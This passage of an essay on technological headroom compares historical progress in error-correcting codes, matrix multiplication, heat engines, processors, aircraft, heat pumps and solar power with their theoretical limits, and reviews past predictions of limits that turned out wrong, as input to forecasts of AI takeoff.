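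Their success led researchers back to an idea more than thirty years old. In a doctoral thesis at MIT around 1960, Robert Gallager had proposed low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, in which each check covers only a few bits and the decoder also revises its confidence in rounds. The computers of the time were too slow for them. Forney, who worked in the 1960s at the company that held the patents, told Science News that the company never seriously considered using the codes. After several groups rediscovered them in the 1990s, researchers found that the codes worked better if some bits took part in more checks than others.

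*On the design of low-density parity-check codes* (Chung, Forney and colleagues, 2001) describes a code with a threshold 0.0045 dB from the Shannon limit. With infinitely long blocks, it would need only 0.1% more power than the minimum. In a simulation with blocks of ten million bits, a simpler code came within 0.04 dB of the limit, which is 0.9% more power than the minimum.

A smoothly slowing curve fits this history badly. A logistic curve drawn through the table's first two rows predicts a gap of 1.1 dB in 1992 and 0.7 dB in 2001, and doesn't reach 0.04 dB until about 2046. The actual gap was at first larger than the curve predicts, then smaller. Turbo codes removed about 70% of the gap that the NASA standard had left, and LDPC codes removed almost all the rest within eight years. These gains came at a headroom of about 2, where steam engines and desalination plants had already slowed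 to a third of their earlier pace.

The limit was still an excellent guide to how much anyone could gain. Even a perfect code would have saved only about half the power that good codes used before 1993, and since 2001 there has been almost nothing left to save on this kind of channel.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and neural networks do most of their arithmetic by multiplying matrices. The usual method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices calculates each entry in the product by combining a row of the first with a column of the second, which takes n multiplications. The product has n² entries, so the whole calculation takes n³ multiplications.

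The number of arithmetic steps a method takes to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as a power of n. The lowest power that methods can get arbitrarily close to is called the exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω. It is at most 3, because the usual method takes about n³ steps, and at least 2, because any method has to produce n² entries.

Quanta Magazine (2021) recounts that in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices takes eight multiplications, and found a way to do it with seven. Strassen's method multiplies sums and differences of entries, and uses most of the products more than once. Two of the seven products, as the University of Illinois' *MM notes* write them, are

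p4 = a11(b12 − b22)

p5 = (a11 + a12)b22

Adding p4 and p5 gives a11b12 + a12b22, the top right entry of the result. Strassen's formulas reuse p4 in the bottom right entry and p5 in the top left.

The same formulas work when the entries are themselves matrices, so a program can cut a large matrix into four blocks, apply the formulas, and repeat the process inside each block. Doubling n then multiplies the work by about seven instead of eight, so the total grows as n^2.81. The method's extra additions don't affect the exponent, because adding large matrices takes far less work than multiplying them.

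In the 21 years after Strassen's discovery, the exponent for matrix multiplication fell by 0.43, reaching 2.376 in 1990 with the work of Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd. Over the next 34 years it fell only to 2.371, so average progress per year was more than a hundred times slower.

Nearly all the work after 1990 refined one approach, the laser method. *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* explains that the method starts from some other calculation that can be done efficiently in bulk and extracts matrix products from it. Researchers made small gains by analysing larger and larger versions of Coppersmith and Winograd's starting calculation, and eventually proved that going further this way could not achieve much more.

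Many computer scientists believed that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues' "extreme confidence" in that value but had never seen a strong argument for it. Quanta Magazine (2024) also described n² as the lowest possible value. The best lower bounds offered little guidance, since they showed only that multiplying matrices takes at least a few times n² multiplications, which is compatible with an exponent of 2.

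### The answer is 9/4

In late September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent is below 2.258, and in early October another that it is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The new approach starts from polynomials, which computers can multiply efficiently. To multiply two polynomials with 100 coefficients each, a program can evaluate both at 199 points, multiply the values at each point, and reconstruct the answer from the results, rather than multiply all 10,000 pairs of coefficients.

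Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, explain how the AI-generated proof gets matrix products from polynomial multiplication. One large polynomial multiplication has obvious room for two smaller ones, at its low and high ends. The proof fits a third into the middle. Repeating this step gives many matrix multiplications from a few polynomial ones.

Outside researchers soon found other routes to the same bound. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) simplifies the argument, while *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) and Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) turn it into explicit algorithms. Amanov and colleagues also proved that the ingredients of the October proof cannot give an exponent below 9/4, but left open whether another method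 could.

On November 24, OpenAI published a proof that no method of matrix multiplication can have an exponent below 9/4, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If a method had a lower exponent, using it repeatedly would shrink a certain kind of network, which checks whether all the items in a list are different. The networks would eventually become smaller than the minimum set by a separate theorem, so no such method exists. The computer proof-checker Lean has verified the value of the exponent.

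Before these results, anyone who believed that the limit was 2 would have put the remaining distance at 2.371 − 2 = 0.371. The true distance was 2.371 − 2.25 = 0.121, about a third of that. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ignoring constant factors, this meant that the number of operations could fall by a factor of at most 3, rather than 31.

Maier suggests that the new result would explain why decades of methods stalled near 2.37. That can only be part of the explanation, because those methods stopped well short of 2.25. By 1990, researchers had covered 83% of the distance from 3 to the true value of 2.25, and they added half a percentage point in the next 34 years. The limits of the laser method explain the stall better than how close 2.25 was. Once OpenAI's models found a different approach, they covered the remaining distance within weeks.

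### Why everyday software hasn't changed

Most programs still multiply matrices in the classical way, with the steps rearranged to suit the chip, and a few use Strassen's method for large matrices. An exponent describes how the work grows as matrices get larger, but ignores constant factors. For the methods with the lowest exponents, these factors are so big that the classical method is faster at any size people use. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of OpenAI's October results, notes that the original 9/4 proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size".

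Even Strassen's method saves little in practice. One round avoids one block multiplication in eight, so it saves at most 12.5% of the work, but it needs 18 block additions where the classical method needs 4. For each addition, the chip has to fetch and store whole blocks of numbers, which can use up the time saved. AI chips also have circuits designed for the classical method, which speed up other patterns of calculation less.

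The November proof also shows that, for every finite n, multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000 the minimum is 500 million, while the classical method takes a trillion multiplications. Everyday software could therefore reduce this count by a factor of at most 2,000, and it has achieved almost none of that reduction in the half-century since Strassen's discovery.

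### Reading pace from distance

Progress on codes and matrix multiplication stalled when one family of methods stopped producing improvements, and a new approach then quickly covered most of the remaining distance. During a stall, a forecaster could not have predicted when this would happen from the distance or the recent pace. Mathematical fields may be more prone to such jumps than heavy industry, because anyone can copy a new algorithm, while companies have to replace old smelters plant by plant. We can't tell from these two cases how common the jumps are, though, because both are well known partly since someone found the missing idea, and other problems may stay stuck.

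The cases differ in what researchers knew about the limit. Shannon had proved that no code could beat channel capacity and that codes could get arbitrarily close to it, so all of the remaining gap was room for improvement. For matrix multiplication, an exponent of 2 was only the lowest that nobody had ruled out. The distance to such a limit is the most improvement that could remain, and the true amount may be much smaller. Forecasters of AI progress face similar uncertainty about the entropy of text, which limits how well any language model can predict it.

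A long period without progress doesn't prove that a limit is close. The standard fast method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, takes a number of steps proportional to N log N for N data points, and nobody had improved on that bound since the 1960s. Aaronson reports that OpenAI lowered it in 2026 and proved that the minimum number of steps, in a standard theoretical model, is close to N times the square root of log N. For a million data points, that leaves room for about a 4.5-fold improvement, ignoring constant factors.

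The matrix multiplication record was almost as far from 9/4 in early 2026 as in 1990, but the pace of progress changed sharply once AI systems worked on the problem. This bears directly on takeoff, because the pace depended on who was looking for new methods and how capable they were, and no one could have inferred this from the distance.

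## Why do technologies stop far short of their limits?

Progress on codes and matrix multiplication stalled because nobody had the next idea. Engineers who build physical machines often know how to get closer to a limit but choose not to, because the improved machine may be too slow or too hot, or may cost more than its buyers would gain.

### Efficiency costs speed

An engine that reached the Carnot limit would produce no power. Heat flows only from hotter things to colder ones, and it flows faster when the temperature difference is larger. To reach the limit, an engine would have to keep its fluid exactly as hot as the furnace while taking in heat, and then no heat would flow into the fluid. Saito and Tasaki (2016), in *Universal trade-off relation between power and efficiency for heat engines*, proved that no engine that produces power can reach the Carnot limit.

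Consider an engine that works between a furnace at Th = 840 K and surroundings at Tc = 300 K, for which the Carnot limit is 64%. Let T be the temperature of the fluid while it takes in heat, and suppose the engine has no other losses. Heat enters at the rate K(Th − T), where K measures how easily heat passes through the boiler wall. The engine turns a fraction 1 − Tc/T of that heat into work, so its power is

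P = K(Th − T)(1 − Tc/T)

A hotter fluid makes better use of each joule but takes in fewer joules per second.

| Fluid temperature | Efficiency | Power, relative to the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 840 K | 64% | 0% |
| 800 K | 63% | 18% |
| 700 K | 57% | 59% |
| 600 K | 50% | 88% |
| 502 K | 40% | 100% |
| 400 K | 25% | 81% |

Setting the derivative of P to zero shows that power peaks at T = √(Th × Tc), which is 502 K here. The efficiency at that point is

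efficiency at maximum power = 1 − √(Tc/Th)

or 40%. Johal and Jayannavar (2019), in *The many avatars of Curzon-Ahlborn efficiency*, trace the formula back to 1929, although it carries the names of two physicists who rediscovered it in 1975. The Carnot limit divided by this efficiency equals 1 + √(Tc/Th), which always lies between 1 and 2. In this model, an engine that runs at full power therefore gives up less than half of its possible efficiency.

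Esposito, Kawai and colleagues (2010) list 13 power plants in *Efficiency at maximum power of low dissipation Carnot engines*. The coal-fired station at West Thurrock in England worked between 838 K and 298 K. Its Carnot limit was 64%, the formula for efficiency at maximum power gives 40%, and the plant achieved 36%. Plants can also exceed the formula's value, as the Belgian nuclear plant Doel 4 did by reaching 35% where the formula gives 29%. Losses that the simple model leaves out lower a real plant's efficiency, but operators who pay for fuel have a reason to raise it by running below maximum power. Holubec and Ryabov (2015), in *Efficiency at and near Maximum Power of Low-Dissipation Heat Engines*, show that running exactly at maximum power is uneconomical. In the table above, giving up 12% of the power raises efficiency from 40% to 50%.

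The 13 plants had headrooms of between 1.4 and 2.6, and the need for power can account for much of that, but it could not explain a headroom of a thousand in a heat engine. Speed can increase energy use far more in other machines. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, notes that electronic circuits running slowly at very low voltages may use 100 times less energy than ordinary ones.

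### Heat stopped processor clocks

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it performs per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues compiled data on 790 processors in *CPU DB* and found that clock speeds rose about 200-fold between Intel's 80386, released in 1985, and the Pentium 4 of the early 2000s, or roughly 30% a year. The rise slowed after 2000 and had nearly stopped by 2005. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) gives 3 GHz for chips in 2008 and a maximum of 5 to 6 GHz in 2022, which is growth of 4% to 5% a year.

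Until then, chipmakers had benefited from Dennard scaling, a rule that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues published in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. If engineers shrink every dimension by 30%, the capacitance falls by 30%, the voltage can fall by 30%, and the transistor can switch about 40% faster. It then uses about half as much power (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4) and takes up about half the area. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, and give off no more heat.

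Dennard scaling ended because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor is a switch that turns on when its voltage passes a threshold, but some current leaks through even when it is off. Lowering the threshold by about 100 millivolts increases this leakage roughly tenfold. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) explains that leakage had become a significant part of total power once supply voltages reached 1 to 1.2 volts. Lowering the voltage and the threshold further would have raised a fast chip's total power. If engineers shrink a transistor by 30% without lowering its voltage, its power stays the same while its area halves, so the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation.

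Chips were already hot by then. Voltages had fallen more slowly than Dennard's rule required. Designers had also divided each instruction into more, shorter steps, which let them raise clock speeds faster than transistors improved. The 80386 used two steps and a late Pentium 4 more than thirty. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that clock speeds would have reached only about 500 megahertz if they had kept pace with the transistors. Heat per square millimetre rose more than 32-fold between 1985 and 2005. According to *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018), a whole processor's power grew about a hundredfold over the 1980s and 1990s, after which designers held it flat or reduced it.

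In 2004, Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling. Markov also recalls that the industry once forecast 10 GHz for a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4 GHz. The forecasters had assumed solutions that nobody had yet developed.

Transistors kept getting faster after processor clock speeds stopped rising, and some experimental devices can switch at terahertz rates, about 200 times the clock speed of today's fastest processors. In 2004, a forecaster who measured headroom by transistor switching speed would have seen plenty of room for faster clocks and missed the actual constraint, which was how much heat a chip could shed at a reasonable cost.

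### Gains that cost more than they are worth

Aircraft builders have known for half a century how to fly passengers much faster than they do. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*, ocean liners travelled between continents at about 35 km/h in 1900, and the Boeing 707 flew at 885 km/h by 1958, an average increase of 5.6% a year. Speed has hardly changed since, and a Boeing 787 cruises only a few percent faster than the 707. Astronauts in low orbit travel at about 28,000 km/h, so airliners have headroom of at least a factor of 30.

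Concorde flew passengers across the Atlantic at about 2,150 km/h from 1976 to 2003. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which add drag and reach the ground as a loud boom. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet, and noise rules largely confined its supersonic flight to the sea. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and no supersonic airliner has done so since they retired.

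Passengers also gained less from each further increase in speed. A 5,600-kilometre Atlantic crossing takes 160 hours at the speed of a liner in 1900, 6.3 hours at a 707's speed and 2.6 hours at Concorde's. The 707 saved more than six days over the liner, while Concorde saved less than another four hours on a trip that also includes time at two airports.

Heat pumps show a similar pattern. Like a refrigerator, a heat pump uses work to move heat from a cold place to a warm one, in this case from outdoors into a room. Its coefficient of performance (COP) is the heat it delivers per unit of work. An electric heater has a COP of 1. The thermodynamic limit for a heat pump is

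maximum COP = Th/(Th − Tc)

where Th is the temperature of the room and Tc that of the air outside. For a room at 20 °C (293 K) and outdoor air at 10 °C, the limit is 293/10, or about 30. Real heat pumps manage about 4. *Time series of heat demand and heat pump efficiency* cites German field measurements of 3.6 to 4.2 for four systems that drew their heat from water.

A heat pump with a COP of 4 and a limit of 30 has a headroom of more than 7, but *Can Economic Growth Last?* puts real heat pumps within a factor of two or three of their limit. Both estimates can be right, because they can refer to different temperatures. To collect heat quickly, a heat pump's outdoor coil has to be colder than the surrounding air, perhaps 0 °C. To heat the room quickly, the pump may have to supply the radiators with water at 45 °C. The limit between those temperatures is 318/45, or about 7, so a pump with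 a COP of 4 has a headroom of only 1.8. The remaining factor of about 4 comes from the temperature differences that drive heat into and out of the machine. According to *Maximum efficiency of low-dissipation heat pumps at given heating load* (2021), a heat pump reaches its maximum COP only when it delivers almost no heat.

A household could recover part of that factor with larger coils and underfloor heating, which warms a room with cooler water, but it would have to pay for them. Suppose a home needs 12,000 kWh of heat a year. An electric heater would use 12,000 kWh of electricity, a heat pump with a COP of 4 would use 3,000, and a perfect heat pump would use about 400. Switching from the electric heater to the ordinary heat pump saves 9,000 kWh a year, and further improvements to the pump could save at most about 2,600 more.

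Many homes don't get the performance that existing heat pumps can provide. *Estimation of energy efficiency of heat pumps in residential buildings* analysed operating data from air-source heat pumps and found that, at −6 to −3 °C outside, 18.3% had a typical COP (heat delivered per unit of electricity) of 3.0 to 3.5, while 11.2% were below 2.0. The less efficient group therefore used at least 50% more electricity for the same heat, though differences in the houses and their radiators may explain some of the gap.

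### Old equipment stays in use

Even when a better machine is worth buying for a new plant, it may not be worth replacing a working machine with it. The owner of an old plant has already paid to build it, so replacing it saves money only if the new plant's total cost, including construction, is lower than the old plant's running cost. Hydro's pilot aluminium cells use 13% less electricity than the world average. If electricity makes up a third of the cost of the metal, they cut that cost by about 4%, which will rarely pay for a new smelter.

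The resulting delay depends on how long equipment lasts. If plants last 40 years and companies replace the same number every year, the average plant is 20 years old. In an industry that improves by 1% to 1.5% a year, a plant of that age uses 22% to 35% more energy than the newest one. Slow replacement therefore holds down the industry's average efficiency without stopping the best plants from improving.

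### Progress on another measure

When one measure becomes expensive to improve, engineers often turn to another that serves the same buyers. Processor makers in the mid-2000s could have paid for cooling with something like liquid nitrogen. Instead, as *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) describes, they used the extra transistors that each generation still gave them to put several processors, called cores, on each chip.

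This saves energy because power depends on the square of the voltage, and a slower circuit can run at a lower voltage. Suppose a core at half speed needs only 80% of the voltage. It then uses 0.5 × 0.8², or 32%, of the original power. Two such cores do as much work as the original using 64% of the power, if the work can be split between them. Dennard and colleagues projected that over two generations of chips, a modest cut in voltage would allow four times as many processors, each 32% faster, with no increase in the chip's total power.

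Adding cores speeds up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. *Thermodynamic Computing* reports that multicore chips did not match the earlier pace, when performance doubled every 18 to 24 months. But The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 results from a standard processor test and finds that scores kept rising between 2017 and 2024. The plateau in clock speed harmed AI less than it harmed most software, because the matrix multiplications in a neural network split easily into parts that run in parallel.

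Solar power has improved mostly by getting cheaper. The price of silicon solar cells fell about 200-fold between 1977 and 2014, from roughly $77 per watt to less than 40 cents. Over the same period, the efficiency of the best silicon cells less than doubled, to about 25%. Higher efficiency therefore accounts for less than a factor of two in the price drop, so the cost of a square metre of cell must have fallen more than a hundredfold. Manufacturers achieved this with cheaper silicon, thinner wafers and much larger factories.

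Distance from the efficiency limit would have been a poor guide to the growth of solar power. A cell made of silicon alone can't get much above 29% efficiency, its paradigm limit, while thermodynamics would allow more than 80% under concentrated sunlight. Cells that stack several rarer semiconductors are more efficient than silicon, but they have been so expensive that they are mainly used on satellites. Most buyers on the ground have enough space, so a cheaper panel is better for them than a more efficient one.

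### Do plateaus end when a new design arrives?

Someone who expects fast progress could object that all these plateaus belong to particular designs. A 2016 post on the science and technology blog Nintil reviewed dozens of historical trends and made this argument, concluding that a technology tends to improve at a steady rate until it can't, and that people then switch to another.

A new technology can end a plateau. LEDs ended the long plateau of the filament bulb, and power stations got past one that Lienhard had thought permanent in 1979. Engineers combined the steam plant with a gas turbine, which burns fuel at temperatures that a boiler could not withstand and uses its hot exhaust to make the steam. IEEE Spectrum puts the growth in efficiency over the twentieth century at 1.5% a year for steam turbines alone, and at 1.8% if the series ends with combined plants. Compounded over a hundred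 years, that difference made combined plants about a third more efficient than steam turbines by 2000.

Airliner speed does not fit this pattern. A new design flew more than twice as fast for 27 years, but then airlines went back to 1958 speeds. Processors are a mixed case because their performance started growing again, but more slowly, and clock speeds stayed almost flat for two decades.

LEDs and combined-cycle plants succeeded because they removed the constraint that had held back the older design. An LED doesn't need a white-hot wire, and a gas turbine doesn't need a boiler that can withstand the temperature of its flame. Fuel use and noise kept other airliners slow, and Concorde, though faster, made both worse.

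The claim that plateaus last only until a new design arrives is also hard to disprove, because anyone can say that the design that will end a current plateau hasn't arrived yet. For a forecast of AI takeoff, how long a plateau lasts matters as much as whether it ends. Matrix multiplication went 34 years between big improvements, and airliner speed has been flat for 68 years. A forecaster who knows which constraint is holding a technology back can at least ask whether anyone has a design that would remove it.

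### What AI research labour could change

If AI systems could do the work of millions of researchers, they would probably do the most to end plateaus caused by missing ideas. OpenAI's models did this for matrix multiplication within weeks. Plateaus that exist because engineers turned to other measures of performance might also end, since a large enough workforce could pursue all the measures at once if it had a reason to. Faster clocks would help programs that can't be split across processors, but few buyers would pay for a more efficient solar panel that made their electricity more expensive.

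When a technology meets another constraint before its physical limit, further progress depends on what that constraint is. Dennard and colleagues calculated that chips could use half as much energy per operation if manufacturers eliminated the small differences in threshold voltage between chips. This is an engineering problem that more research could help to solve. Leakage is harder to avoid, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross a transistor that is switched off, and at a given temperature no refinement of the ordinary transistor can stop them. Researchers would have to run chips much colder or develop a different kind of switch.

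Research cannot remove the trade-off between power and efficiency, but it can let an engine deliver more power at a given efficiency. In the engine described above, power is proportional to K, the ease with which heat passes through the boiler wall. If engineers made K 1.7 times larger, the engine could run at 57% efficiency and deliver as much power as it previously did at 40%. Better designs might achieve some of this increase without extra material, and the rest would take more metal.

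Research labour can make a product cheaper to design, but it does less to reduce the cost of fuel and materials. AI engineers could design a new Concorde for a fraction of the original development cost. Its airline would still have to buy the large amount of fuel needed to fly at twice the speed of sound. AI that could run factories as well as laboratories might lower fuel and material costs too, but only as fast as it could build the factories.

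Installed equipment is the obstacle that research does least to remove, because someone has to build the replacements. How much this matters for AI depends on the equipment. If sales of AI chips have grown steadily at the rate Epoch AI reports, about 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold is less than a year old. A better chip can therefore provide most of the world's AI computing power within a year or two of reaching full production. Power stations last for decades, and their total capacity grows far more slowly, so an equally large improvement in their design would take much longer to spread.

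## How often have stated limits been wrong?

An estimate of headroom can't be more accurate than the limit it uses. No one has broken Carnot's limit or Shannon's, but engineers also state limits that depend on the materials, designs or trends of their day. Experts stated several such limits between 1979 and 2005, and enough time has passed to check them.

### Steam power stations

In 1979 Lienhard wrote that the efficiency of steam power plants could "never again be significantly improved by human ingenuity". The best plants of the time turned about 40% of their fuel's heat into electricity, and Lienhard thought materials and the second law of thermodynamics would prevent plants from converting much more.

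Coal plants have since become about a quarter more efficient. GE's *Supercritical Thinking* (2016) reports a record of 47.5% at Karlsruhe, Germany, and Power Magazine's *China's Pingshan Phase II Sets New Bar* gives 49.37% for a Chinese unit that started up in April 2022. GMT8 Press reports 50.05% for a newer Chinese unit with steam at 631 °C, although that figure may include the electricity the plant itself uses.

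Hotter steam explains only a small part of the gain. Large plants in the 1970s typically used steam at about 540 °C, for which the Carnot limit is 62% with a condenser at 40 °C. Pingshan's steam is at about 600 °C, which raises the limit to 64%. Most of the improvement came from getting closer to the limit, through higher pressures, better turbines and reheating the steam partway through its expansion. Lienhard was therefore wrong to think that engineers had reached the highest efficiency their materials allowed.

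Raising efficiency from 40% to 49.4% cuts the coal burned per unit of electricity by 19%, which matters a great deal to a plant's owner. But the increase took 43 years, at about 0.5% a year, while early steam engines improved by 3.1% a year, so Lienhard was right that the era of rapid improvement had ended.

Combined-cycle plants, which add a gas turbine to the steam plant, have reached much higher efficiencies. China Daily (2025) gives an efficiency of 64.1% for a unit at Anji that entered service in November 2025. Gas-plant figures usually leave out the heat carried off by water vapour in the exhaust. Including it would lower this figure to roughly 58%, still far above the efficiency of any plant that uses steam alone.

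By Lienhard's rule for replacements, combined-cycle plants probably don't count, because the gas turbine produces about two-thirds of their power. But he did not apply the rule strictly. His steam series includes both piston engines and turbines, and its 1902 entry is an engine with a binary cycle, in which waste heat from the steam boils a second fluid to produce more work. Combined-cycle plants also add a second cycle to the steam cycle, but at higher temperatures rather than lower ones.

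The right boundary depends on what someone wants to forecast. Lienhard's statement was a reasonable guide to the future of steam turbines, but it would have misled anyone forecasting how much electricity the world could get from a given amount of fuel.

It would also have been a poor guide to the average plant. The average efficiency of China's coal plants rose from 29.9% in 1995 to 40.6% in 2024, according to APEC, a forum of Asia-Pacific economies. The average Chinese plant is now about as efficient as the world's best plants were when Lienhard wrote, and its efficiency has risen about twice as fast as the record.

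### Computer operations per watt

In 2005 the computer engineer Michael Frank estimated how much arithmetic the chips of the day could do with a watt of power. Frank's *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* put the maximum at around 10 billion 64-bit operations per second per watt, or 10^10 FLOP/J. The estimate has three steps:

1. A signal inside a chip used about 10,000 electrons, and each needed about one electronvolt of energy so that random heat would not flip the signal. Each signal therefore took about 10^-15 joules.
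2. A chip that turns all this energy into heat can do about 10^15 simple logic operations per joule.
3. Multiplying or adding two 64-bit numbers takes about 100,000 logic operations, which leaves 10^10 FLOP/J.

The most efficient supercomputers now do about seven times better. The June 2026 Green500 ranking (TOP500, 2026) lists KAIROS, a French machine, in first place at 73.28 billion operations per second per watt. The true improvement is more than sevenfold, because the ranking measures whole computers, including memory and the links between chips, while Frank assumed an ideal chip that spent energy only on arithmetic.

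This is a weak example of a broken limit, though, because Frank didn't expect chips to keep using 10,000 electrons per signal. He thought ordinary transistors might get down to about 100, which would raise the maximum to a trillion operations per second per watt. KAIROS is at 7% of that. A different kind of device that used one electron per signal could gain another factor of 100. Frank argued that progress beyond that point would require reversible computing, in which circuits recover and reuse the energy of their signals.

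Frank's dates have been less accurate. He calculated that at the historical rate of improvement, with energy efficiency doubling every 1.5 years, ordinary transistors would reach their limit in 2015 and single-electron devices would reach theirs in 2025. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites studies that found doublings every 1.5 years up to 2000 but only every 2.7 years afterwards. A 10,000-fold improvement takes just over 13 doublings, or 20 years at the old pace and 36 at the new one. The slower pace alone would move the second date from 2025 to 2041, even if Frank had the distance exactly right. As of 2023, Ho and colleagues thought the energy efficiency of the current kind of chip could still improve about 200-fold.

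The limit was also uncertain. Less than a year before giving the 2005 figure, Frank had assumed a tenth as much energy per signal in *Reversible Computing* (2004), which implies a maximum of 100 billion operations per second per watt. By that estimate, today's most efficient supercomputers still haven't reached the limit for 2004 technology. Ho and colleagues point out that because Frank gave no range of uncertainty for the 2005 figure, it is unclear whether later chips are consistent with it.

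### Leakage and the end of Moore's law

In *Nanocomputing Technology Requirements*, Frank (2005) thought that leakage through switched-off transistors might stop them from becoming more than about ten times as energy-efficient, with "~4-8 years left on the clock".

Many chip engineers had similar worries. Ho and colleagues report that leakage grew from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with 1,000-nanometre features to about 10% at 100 nanometres. If that trend had continued, leakage would have matched switching power at around 46 nanometres, a size that chipmakers reached in about 2008. Industry roadmaps from the early 2000s therefore projected that leakage would dominate chip power by the late 2000s. But a 2014 study found that leakage accounted for less than 2% of a processor's energy use.

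A new transistor, the FinFET, made much of the difference. In the older flat design, the gate that switches the transistor sits on top of the channel that carries the current, so it has little control over current deeper down. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides, which shuts off the current much more completely. Ho and colleagues calculate that a chip with 80 billion transistors would lose 520 watts to leakage if each leaked as much as some flat transistors do. With FinFETs, the loss could be about a hundredth of a watt.

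But the forecast had already failed by the late 2000s, and the first mass-produced processors to use FinFETs didn't come out until 2012. Before then, chipmakers had introduced better gate insulation, which reduced one kind of leakage. They had also largely stopped lowering threshold voltages, although this left clock speeds nearly flat. The roadmaps were right that leakage would come to dominate under the old approach, but chipmakers abandoned that approach before it did.

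In a related prediction, the physicist Laszlo Kish warned in 2002 that thermal noise could abruptly end Moore's law within six to eight years. Random motion of electrons makes the voltage on a circuit fluctuate, and the fluctuations grow as the circuit's parts get smaller. If chipmakers also kept lowering the supply voltage to limit heat, the noise would eventually cause too many errors. Kish's reasoning about noise was sound, but the fall in supply voltages slowed, and the number of transistors per chip continued to rise long after 2010.

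Engineers avoided both outcomes without breaking a physical limit. At room temperature, the gate voltage of an ordinary transistor must change by at least 60 millivolts to reduce the current tenfold as the transistor switches off. FinFETs come closer to this limit than flat transistors did, but they can't beat it.

### Telephone modems

Modems sent computer data over telephone lines as audible signals. In the mid-1980s the fastest models for ordinary lines sent 9,600 bits per second. By 1996 they could send 33,600, which engineers widely believed was close to the maximum.

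Shannon's formula seemed to confirm this. The telephone network carried a band of frequencies about 3,100 hertz wide, which is enough for speech. If the signal is 2,500 times as strong as the noise, the capacity of such a channel is

C = 3,100 × log2(1 + 2,500) ≈ 35,000 bits per second

Within two years, modems were on sale that could receive up to 56,000 bits per second over the same wires. Shannon's theorem was still correct, but much of the noise in the calculation came from the telephone companies' own equipment.

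By the 1990s most telephone exchanges were digital. They measured the voltage on a customer's line 8,000 times a second and rounded each measurement to one of 256 levels. The rounding errors acted as noise for a modem. But internet providers could connect to the telephone network digitally and choose the levels themselves. The exchange near the customer then converted the levels into voltages, and the customer's modem only had to recognise which level each voltage stood for. If it could reliably tell 128 levels apart, each voltage carried seven bits, and 8,000 voltages a second carried 56,000 bits.

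This worked only for downloads. The exchange still rounded signals from the customer, so the first of these modems uploaded at no more than 33,600 bits per second.

Telephone companies later removed the other restriction, the 3,100-hertz band. The network's equipment had imposed it, but over short distances the copper wires could carry frequencies above a megahertz. Broadband services that used the wider band reached millions of bits per second. Engineers estimating a telephone line's capacity had treated bandwidth and noise as properties of the wire, but both depended largely on the equipment at the exchange.

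### Innovation as a whole

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner applied the idea of a ceiling to technology in general. He estimated that the world had reached 85% of its economic limit and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. The economic limit covers only technologies worth developing. A canal across the United States, for example, would be physically possible but not economically feasible.

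Huebner took 7,198 important events since the Middle Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by the world's population. By this measure, innovation per person peaked in the nineteenth century, and the bell-shaped curve Huebner fitted to the data peaked in 1873. Huebner's limit was the total number of innovations there would ever be, calculated by multiplying the curve by population and adding up all the years, past and future.

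Huebner's choice of curve guaranteed a ceiling on total innovation. A bell curve falls towards zero so quickly that the total under it is finite, whatever the data. Huebner did compare it with a model in which innovation per person rises exponentially, and the data clearly favoured the bell curve. But innovation per person can also fall without any ceiling on the total. If it halved every time the population doubled, the world would produce the same number of innovations each year, and the total would keep growing. Huebner counted more innovations in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but the rate per person fell because population grew even faster.

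If 7,198 events were 85% of the total, only about 1,300 more would ever happen. The fitted curve also implied that by 2024 innovation per person would be below the highest rate of the Dark Ages. Scoring the forecast strictly would require extending the same list using the same criteria, which is difficult because historians often need decades to recognise which inventions mattered.

Huebner's supporting evidence, the number of patents granted to US residents relative to population, is easier to check. This rate had peaked in 1916 and then declined, although it was rising again in the 1990s. The peak on Huebner's chart is below 400 patents per million people a year, but by 2019 the rate was about 500. The series no longer follows a bell curve, though more patents don't necessarily mean more innovation, since companies also file them for legal protection.

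Huebner offered another explanation, that innovation was approaching a limit of the human brain. He listed artificial intelligence among the inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again. If he was right about the brain, the limit applied to human researchers and could rise once machines did research too.

A more general weakness of curve fitting is that data from a technology's early growth provide almost no information about its ceiling. Suppose a technology follows a logistic curve and its growth rate starts at 5% a year. At 1% of its ceiling, it is still growing by 4.95% a year. If the ceiling were ten times higher, the growth rate at that same level would be 4.995%. Historical records are far too noisy to reveal such a small difference.

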